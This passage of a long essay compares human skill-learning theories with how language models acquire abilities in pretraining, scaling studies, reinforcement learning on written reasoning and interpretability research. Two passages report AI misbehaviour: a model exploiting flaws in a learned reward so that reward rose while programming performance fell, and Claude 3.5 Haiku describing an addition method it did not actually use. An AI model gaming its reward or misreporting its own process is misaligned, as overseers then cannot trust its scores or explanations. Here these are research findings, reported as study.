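Models that never developed the grammatical links did worse on all three measures and showed no sudden improvement in grammar. They still did much better than chance on BLiMP, so they had learned some grammar in another way. Their loss had a separate early drop at around 6,000 steps. The team attributes this drop to an alternative strategy, which they suggest treats a sentence more like an unordered bag of words and relies less on which words are near the gap.

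When the team lifted the penalty early, after 3,000 steps, the grammatical links appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss also ended up slightly lower, though this advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted it after the alternative strategy had taken hold, the model never showed the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention. The worst time to lift it was while the alternative strategy was forming.

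The penalty may itself do some harm, because it blocks attention between related words regardless of what the model would have used that attention for. The runs in which the team removed the penalty are therefore more informative. They show that a model can miss a stage and not recover it later. They also show that the stage normally competes with another useful way of predicting words, and that a strategy that is easy to learn early can keep the model from learning a better mixture of strategies.

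Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, with a different result. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeat of an earlier token pair, which was 31.7% of the tokens, so training did little to reward copying. This model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended 66% below the ordinary model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

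The altered model did about as well as the ordinary one on tasks whose answers it could not copy, which is evidence against induction heads being the foundation of in-context learning in general. In one such task, the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" and the correct answer is "Cairo". Over 34 tasks of this kind, the altered model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, even though the altered one never went through the usual sudden drop in loss.

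The scores are low, the main comparison uses one run of each model, and some induction heads remained. Even so, the experiment undermines the idea that models must go through the copying stage first. Grammatical attention was a prerequisite for much of BERT's grammar, but copying seems mostly to have come before the other abilities without supporting them. The order in which abilities appear across checkpoints doesn't distinguish these two cases.

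### Why common and simple patterns come first

The stage models' second claim, that the order is fixed, is therefore only roughly true. Ordinary pretraining repeatedly produces a similar broad sequence, but the order of some tasks varies, and researchers can remove a stage without stopping the rest of the language model's learning.

One reason for the regularity is that training favours common patterns. Suppose learning one pattern would cut the loss by 1 on a tenth of all tokens, and learning another would cut it by 3 on one token in 10,000. The common pattern would lower the average loss by 0.1 and the rare one by 0.0003, so training pushes over 300 times harder towards the common one. Simplicity also affects the order. Learning a word's frequency requires no context, learning a word pair requires one token of context, and an induction head requires two components to work together.

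*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) proposes two properties of text as relevant to induction heads. Frequency is the chance that a token has already appeared in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. If four tokens in a passage are repeats and two of them are followed by the same token as before, reliability is one half. Copying would often predict the next token correctly in text where both are high. Şahin and colleagues' figure of 31.7% suggests that it often does so in ordinary text.

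None of this requires a shift from rules to intuition. As with the addition network, nobody gave these models rules, and there was no deliberation for intuition to replace. The nearest match in the Dreyfus brothers' 1980 table is the first row, where recollection changes from context-free to situational. Early in training, models predict from a word's frequency, and later they predict from the content of the passage. But a Dreyfus novice ignores context because an instructor has supplied context-free rules, while a model ignores it because learning word frequencies is the quickest way to reduce the loss.

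The change-of-kind claim has better support, because models develop new mechanisms as they train, although they do not necessarily lose the old ones. Michaelov and colleagues found that models late in training still gave common words more probability than the longer word sequences justified.

### From grammar to judgment

Grammar tests some of the same abilities as judgment. When the nearest noun in a sentence is not the subject, a model has to disregard an obvious local cue to choose the right verb. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes something similar in two models with 160 million parameters. Partway through training, both models scored below chance on a test that involved names, because the attention heads that copied names were already active while the heads that suppress this copying did not yet help much. In one of the models, the copying heads that had caused mistakes later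 became useful. Human trainees also often learn a habit before they learn its limits.

But the model overrides the local cue because a deeper regularity of the language requires it. Judgment, as defined at the start, also includes seeing when a sound rule should give way and being able to assess why, and a BLiMP score measures neither. Even the hardest tasks Liu and colleagues used have a single correct answer. Good grammar is also weak evidence that a model understands what it is being asked. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues asked for one word that connects "rocking", "wheel" and "high". The answer is "chair", but "rock" got the highest probability, apparently because it resembled a word in the question.

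A second model in Hoogland and colleagues' study gives a reason not to assume that judgment simply comes later in the same sequence. It received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next value. Over the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and give the best average answer. By 40,000 steps, it could work out the rule from the examples. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on inputs with unusually large numbers.

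## Scaling studies and abilities that appear suddenly

The best-known evidence that language models gain abilities suddenly comes from comparing finished models of increasing size, rather than following one model through training. Both methods produce a graph that rises from left to right, and people often confuse them, but only a model in training resembles a person learning a skill. A graph of ability against size is more like a comparison of several adults than a record of one child growing up, because a small finished model never turns into a large one. If models with 10 billion parameters (weights) lack an ability that one with 100 billion has, the graph shows a difference between separate models, not a change in one of them.

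### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in several sizes, could add and subtract three-digit numbers only from 13 billion parameters upward, and longer numbers only at 175 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

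The stage models' first claim is that novices start by applying rules stated in words. In one family of language models, by contrast, extra training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only much larger ones. However, another team soon got similar gains from smaller models of a different design, so the size threshold was not general.

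Wei and his co-authors already saw a problem with the evidence, because on six of the tasks the loss on the correct answers was falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

### How strict scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

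| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

An increase from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five mistakes but barely changes the strict score. The score then rises sharply between 0.8 and 0.99, even though this removes fewer than two more mistakes, so the model seems to have suddenly learned the task.

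To connect this with model size, the three researchers assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, following (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting k tokens right is that chance raised to the power k. For long answers, this smooth formula gives a curve much like the published jumps.

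"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. The study had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance improved smoothly with size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of whether the whole answer was right. With the strict score but many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The study also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives full credit if the correct option gets the highest probability and none otherwise.

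This removes much of the evidence that models change in kind as they grow. The strict scores are still valid, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who needs correct sums does benefit suddenly. As with Logan's practice curves, smooth improvement doesn't prove that large models use the same methods as small ones.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested the checkpoints on twelve sets of questions. The results from all three models fell on the same curves, so a small model performed about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss.

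This partly connects graphs of model size with graphs of training time. Loss falls as a model trains and is also lower in larger models, so differences in size can resemble differences in training time. But the comparison works only for models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

On eight of the twelve sets, performance rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. (A model that gave every correct token a probability of 11% would have this loss.) The team then rescored the exam questions using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold was still there.

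They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and his co-authors had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models were learning the answers. With four options, a model that knows nothing averages 1.5 if it picks one at random with complete confidence, but scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

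It is less clear what changed at the threshold. The models may have learned to handle multiple-choice questions rather than learned the subjects. But a set of reading questions in a similar format improved from the start, and Du's team suggests that the exam questions were harder. The 2026 book *From Approximation to Emergence* rightly recommends not only changing the metric but also checking easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompt, and looking for a change in mechanism.

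### Different outcomes at the same size

Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, so they cannot show how much results vary by chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In one task, the models were trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

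As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely result is that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, and the researcher may report that the ability emerged between the two sizes. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the team made them, so there was a real minimum. But success first became possible at sizes where most runs still failed.

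Strict scoring did not cause the split, because the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes smoothly. They also found two groups when they took a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times. With a certain mix of training data, some runs scored at least 25% on a multiple-choice exam, the level of guessing, while others stayed near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format. This split therefore mostly reflected whether a run had learned the format, not how well it knew the subjects.

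Their grammar experiment is more relevant to how networks acquire rules. The models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. The team then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Most of the six-layer models followed the structural rule every time, and a few never did. Networks of the same size with the same kind of training can therefore learn different rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all learners follow the same sequence.

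The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappear when performance is measured with a smoother score, but the threshold on exam questions and the split between successful and failed runs remain.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Luck also affects when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The models learned it at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

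In the runs the team examined closely, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, the team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier model had mainly failed to attend to the right tokens. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have been gradual between them.

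Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when each of 30 small transformers would learn to copy repeated sequences. He trained them with identical settings on an invented language and watched for a previous-token head, which an induction head needs in order to work. The copying ability typically appeared 975 steps after this head reached a set strength. Since the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, those 975 steps were about 15% of the training needed to reach it. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability equally well, but gave only 50 steps' warning.

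Howe settled on a final rule, with a 300-step window for each prediction, before testing it on new runs. The ability appeared inside the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different language. When he changed how fast the models learned, the delay between the warning sign and the ability changed too, but the sign still came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. For example, if the sign came at step 5,000, the ability would be expected around step 5,950.

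He also designed a language to make his rule fail. In this language, attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the sign appeared in all ten runs where he had made copying impossible to learn. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early change in behaviour. The method works for small models and for abilities whose circuits researchers already understand. Nobody has identified a circuit for judgment that researchers could monitor in the same way.

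### Do models find the same things hard as people?

We expect a person who can solve hard problems to be reliable on easy ones of the same type. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this holds for 32 language models, the newest from 2023. They used questions about addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

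The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people find harder. But they also failed some of the easiest ones, and with few exceptions there was no level of difficulty at which a user could count on a correct answer. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The team describes how a user might see a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92", although it could answer when the same sum was written with a plus sign. These models are long out of date, so the results are useful mainly as a record of how abilities developed. They developed unevenly, and the models improved on hard questions before they had mastered the easy ones.

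Later word-puzzle studies give mixed evidence on whether models and people find the same items difficult. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time. In the Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the items that more people solved, yet the strongest model solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human attempts missed.

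The largest mismatch is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% (9 of 85 questions). These results are from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

### Consistency on easy questions

The most current evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, some with pictures, that most people can answer without special knowledge. They asked 18 models each question six times. Their main score estimates how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

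If a model answers one question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for the group is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single wrong answer among the 24 lowers the group's score from 100% to 5/15, or 33%. This is the same effect as in the ten-token example, used here on purpose to expose small error rates.

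| Model | Correct on a single try | Consistent, all questions | Consistent, mathematics and symbols | Consistent, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

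Newer models have closed much of the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 was twice as consistent on vision questions as 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra is now about as consistent on vision as on questions of reasoning and language (88.9%). It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so most of its remaining mistakes are not random slips. It seems to lack something that a few questions require. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

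People working alone, without a calculator or other tools, also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original questions in the groups right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly's team did not test whether people would be consistent over repeated tries and variants, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is more reliable and better evidence of where the mistakes fall.

People did best on vision questions (84% in a larger set of candidate questions) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). The models did best on mathematics and symbols (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. About 73%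 of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

This reversal may be exaggerated because the team kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. To get a wrong answer from a model with text alone, the question writers probably needed fiddly questions, which people working with pen and paper also get wrong. With pictures, an ordinary question may have been enough. The result is good evidence that models and people have different weak points, but not that questions that are hard for people are generally easy for models, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues, who did not select questions this way, found that human and model difficulty mostly agreed.

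In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle although the question had changed a crucial detail. These mistakes are close to failures of judgment, because the model responded to the familiar pattern and missed what was different about the case. People make them too. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

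Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency on mathematics and symbols from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The stage models' fourth claim is that deliberation gives way to intuition as skill grows. Gemini 4 Carbon can do advanced work, yet it still needed deliberation to be reliable at elementary tasks with symbols.

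## Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

When users raise a model's reasoning effort, it writes more intermediate steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so the model can record a partial result and build on it. Developers train models to do this well mainly through reinforcement learning. This training is the closest parallel to the shift from deliberation to intuition in stage models, because researchers can track how much a model writes as its skill improves.

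### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a pretrained model, R1-Zero, to solve problems without first showing it examples of good reasoning. In a fixed prompt, DeepSeek told the model to reason before answering, but not how to reason. An automatic check then rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, gave each answer a score called its advantage:

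A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0.

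Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. On a separate set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

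DeepSeek also noticed that the word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The company suggests that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may partly explain the late increase in "wait".

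The model already showed reflection before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to the pretrained model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and some of its answers contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero used such words more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

### How the training objective affects length

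Liu's team also argued that the training objective causes some of the growth in length. They describe GRPO as dividing each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones.

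To test this, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the division. Length rose along with reward in both runs, but with the division, length kept rising after the gains in reward had slowed, and wrong answers ended up much longer. The objective in DeepSeek's paper doesn't include this division, so it is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general cause. Penalizing a wrong answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends it, which encourages the model to keep writing. They also analysed PPO, another common algorithm, and found that the average loss on an answer is roughly proportional to

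−R / (T(1 − λ))

where T is the number of tokens, R is the reward minus the reward the algorithm expected, and λ is a setting below 1. For a wrong answer R is negative, so the loss is positive, and making the answer ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. For a correct answer the signs reverse and shorter is better. When they trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it always failed, its answers grew longer even though every one earned the same penalty.

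These effects can't explain why R1-Zero became so much more accurate, and responses still grew somewhat longer with Liu's corrected algorithm. Longer reasoning probably did help with hard problems. But a model can also write more because it keeps failing, so length is a poor measure of how much useful thinking it does.

### The four stages of competence

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report the whole passage from deliberation to fluent performance. The Microsoft team mapped training onto the "four stages of competence", a scheme from management training that appeared in a 1960 textbook by three professors at New York University:

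| Stage | What the team looked for in a model |
| --- | --- |
| Unconscious incompetence | Wrong answers without reasoning |
| Conscious incompetence | Reasoning, but still wrong answers |
| Conscious competence | Reasoning and correct answers |
| Unconscious competence | Correct answers without reasoning |

They used reinforcement learning to train four models on multiple-choice questions about code in less common programming languages, on grade-school mathematics, and on questions of common sense and logic. At first the models' reasoning grew longer while accuracy stayed flat. Then length and accuracy rose together until both levelled off. Finally, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy held. They report that the trained models stayed accurate with reasoning switched off, and conclude that reasoning had been a scaffold the models no longer needed.

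The models' new fluency seems to have been limited to the kind of task they were trained on. The researchers trained models on one kind of task and tested them on the other two. Performance on those two dropped quickly once the models' reasoning began to shorten, and it kept falling as the reasoning got shorter. Shorter reasoning may not have caused the drop, since long training on one task can both shorten reasoning and erode other skills.

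This would be the best evidence for the fourth claim if the study were more solid. Its main graph pools results from several models and tasks, so it doesn't show a rise and fall in any single run. A DeepSeek model listed with 7 billion parameters in the description of the experiment also has 23 billion in the results, and GPT-4o-mini becomes GPT-4o. At least two of the models, o4-mini and the DeepSeek one, had learned to reason before the experiment began, so they were not beginners who answer without reasoning.

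The text gives no figures for the most important claim, that the models remain accurate without reasoning. Readers need to know how accurate the models were without reasoning both before and after training. If the models could already answer most of the questions directly before training, reasoning never gave them much support.

Singh and colleagues also found that the reasoning became less correct as the answers improved. But they counted reasoning as correct only if it skipped no steps, so shorter reasoning would tend to score worse even if nothing in it was false. They acknowledge that brevity doesn't prove a model has internalized a task. Fatemi's analysis suggests a simpler explanation of the curve, which is that training favors longer reasoning while most answers are wrong and shorter reasoning once most are right.

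Even a clear result would be little evidence about the Dreyfus model in particular, because the four stages of competence describe awareness and effort. They don't cover instructed rules or how a learner comes to see a situation differently.

### Does mastery shorten reasoning?

In other training runs, response length followed no single pattern. In *LORE* (2025), a model that judged the relevance of search results wrote shorter responses as it improved, until their length levelled off. The paper suggests that this task needs only a short chain of thought, unlike mathematics or programming. Length also fell in two models in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), perhaps because shorter answers were more likely to finish within the token limit. It grew steadily under a different algorithm in *Re²* (2026). In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), it rose, dipped, recovered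 and stabilized.

Gan, Hao and Liu (2025), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, explain the levelling-off as a trade-off between taking too few steps to solve a problem and taking so many that errors become more likely. They found that stronger models settle on shorter reasoning and that harder tasks need longer reasoning. This fits the idea that skill reduces the need to deliberate, but the study compared different models rather than following one as it learned.

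A more direct test is whether a model writes less about problems it has already mastered. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of training. GRPO gives every answer to such a question an advantage of 0, so these questions created no pressure to change. Yet the model's answers to them grew longer, and words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on easy and hard problems alike. The team attributes this to a habit of hesitating and checking that the model learned on hard problems and that spread to easy ones. This is the opposite of what happens in people, who usually stop talking themselves through a task once they have mastered it.

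Developers can reverse the trend. When all of a model's answers to a question were correct, Wu's team cut off any that were unusually long, so those answers usually lost their reward. On AIME 2024, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 15,498 tokens per answer to 3,342, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. Singh and colleagues observed a drop on other tasks, but shortening a model's reasoning doesn't always cause one. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports that on four tests outside the training domain, average length fell from 5,575 tokens to 3,583 while accuracy rose slightly, from 55.8% to 56.5%.

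*Leash* (2025) reports a similar reduction under a length penalty, from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Planning words such as "first" and "step" fell from 30.5 to 9.2, and the developers suggest that implicit reasoning was replacing explicit planning. But the answers were 63% shorter, so we would expect most of this 70% fall from the change in length alone.

Whether the extra steps help depends on the question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many answers to mathematics questions from three models. The length of an answer made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model usually got right or usually got wrong. It mattered mainly on questions that the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers. The team also found that rewarding length directly could lead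 a model to repeat itself.

### Moving written steps into direct answers

Some researchers deliberately remove written reasoning rather than wait for it to shrink. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), one model learns to write out the steps, a second learns to predict the first model's internal activity, and a third uses these predictions to answer directly. The paper compares this to people who have internalized a concept and go straight to the conclusion.

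Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method, called stepwise internalization. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Training then removes the written steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and trains the model further after each removal. Eventually the model has to produce 408 straight from the question. The loss at each point is

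−log P(y, z₍s+1₎ … z₍m₎ | x)

where x is the question, y the answer, z₁ to z₍m₎ the tokens of the written steps, and s the number removed so far. The table compares this method with two alternatives:

| Task and model | Writes the steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained only on answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% |
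| Grade-school problems, Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| Grade-school problems, Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |

The nine-digit result is strong evidence that deliberation can build a fast skill. GPT-2 Small could not learn the task from answers alone, but after practising with written steps it could answer without them, 11 times as fast as with them. It can't have been recalling answers, as practised people do in Logan's theory, because it had trained on only 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers.

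The results were weaker on grade-school word problems, where Mistral kept about half of the accuracy gain from written steps and Phi-3 kept almost none. Each word problem needs its own sequence of steps, which may be harder to absorb than the fixed procedure for multiplication, and the models are also old and small.

Another approach is to have a model answer slowly, then train it to give the same answers at once. AlphaZero's network was similarly trained to match the results of its search. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) reports that earlier research showed training a model this way can improve its direct answers and reduce the computation needed to produce them.

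By 2026, researchers had several ways to do without long written reasoning, but no general replacement for it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to do without written steps on parity, the task of telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. With eight relevant bits, a model can combine them in seven written steps. These steps form a tree with only three levels, and training removes them in increasingly large groups that match the levels.

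*Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) tests a more practical task, reasoning about long documents. The researchers trained models on this task, then applied only part of the resulting change in the weights. With a quarter of the change applied, the models answered without visible reasoning and kept the benefit of the training. With half applied, visible reasoning returned and one model's answers became 12.4 times as long.

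*Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes replacing written reasoning with a short run of abstract tokens. People can't read these tokens, but the model still works through intermediate steps, so it has hardly moved from deliberation to intuition. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers changed a model's internal activity at one point per question, without changing its weights. The model then answered correctly more often than with full written reasoning, using far fewer tokens. But the researchers derived each change from reasoning the model had already written about that question, so it still had to deliberate first.

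### Fast first, then slow

A pretrained model can answer immediately without being trained to deliberate. It can also write out steps, since its training text contains many worked solutions, but reinforcement learning makes long reasoning routine. Deliberation therefore becomes prominent late in training, and may then become less common on some tasks.

Anderson's account, in which practice merges separate steps into one, fits the last part of this sequence best. Stepwise internalization does something similar, and it worked less well when Deng and colleagues removed the steps faster. The finished skill also seems to be a compressed procedure, as Anderson describes, rather than a store of remembered cases. But his learners merge steps simply by practising. GPT-2 Small merged them because its training removed the written steps, and Wu's model wrote more when it was left to practise.

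The 2021 version of the Dreyfus model, in which experts can deliberate in unusual situations, describes how a trained language model uses reasoning better than how it learns to reason. DeepSeek reports that R1, the model it released after R1-Zero, writes less on simple tasks and more on complex ones, although it still overthinks some simple questions. R1 also rechecks its work in a way that resembles Rousse and Dreyfus's description of experts testing a first intuition. The resemblance is partly due to DeepSeek training R1 on examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people had rewritten in a conversational style.

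Neither theory predicts how language models begin. In both, beginners are slow and deliberate because they have to work from instructions, and they get faster with practice. Language models start with fast answers, many of them poor, and become more accurate by learning to work through written steps first. A pretrained model's quick answer is intuition only in the limited sense that experience shaped it and no written steps came before it, because the model didn't develop it through earlier deliberate practice as an expert would.

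Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check automatically. For more open-ended requests, where judgment matters more, DeepSeek trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer and used that model's scores as the reward. It limited this training to the last 400 steps of R1's final stage, because longer training risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one such run, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

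## How a language model adds two numbers and how it says it does

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer whether or not the written steps describe how the model reached it. A model can also answer without writing any steps and explain its method afterwards. To check such an explanation, researchers need to know how the model computed its answer. They understand this fairly well for only a few tasks, including adding small numbers.

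### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. Haiku answered 95 straight away. Asked how, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers found that it had used a different method.

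Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other used only the last digits, because Haiku, like most adults, has memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The next closest is 85, the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry, so the rough estimate in effect replaces the carrying step.

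A single unit in a network, called a neuron, often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million features, units that more often have one recognizable meaning. To see what each feature did during addition, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer 95.

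That map describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened in Haiku itself. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. The size estimate hardly changed, which is good evidence that the paths are separate. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

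The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic. It helped Haiku correctly predict 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku therefore has a general component for adding, not just a list of remembered sums.

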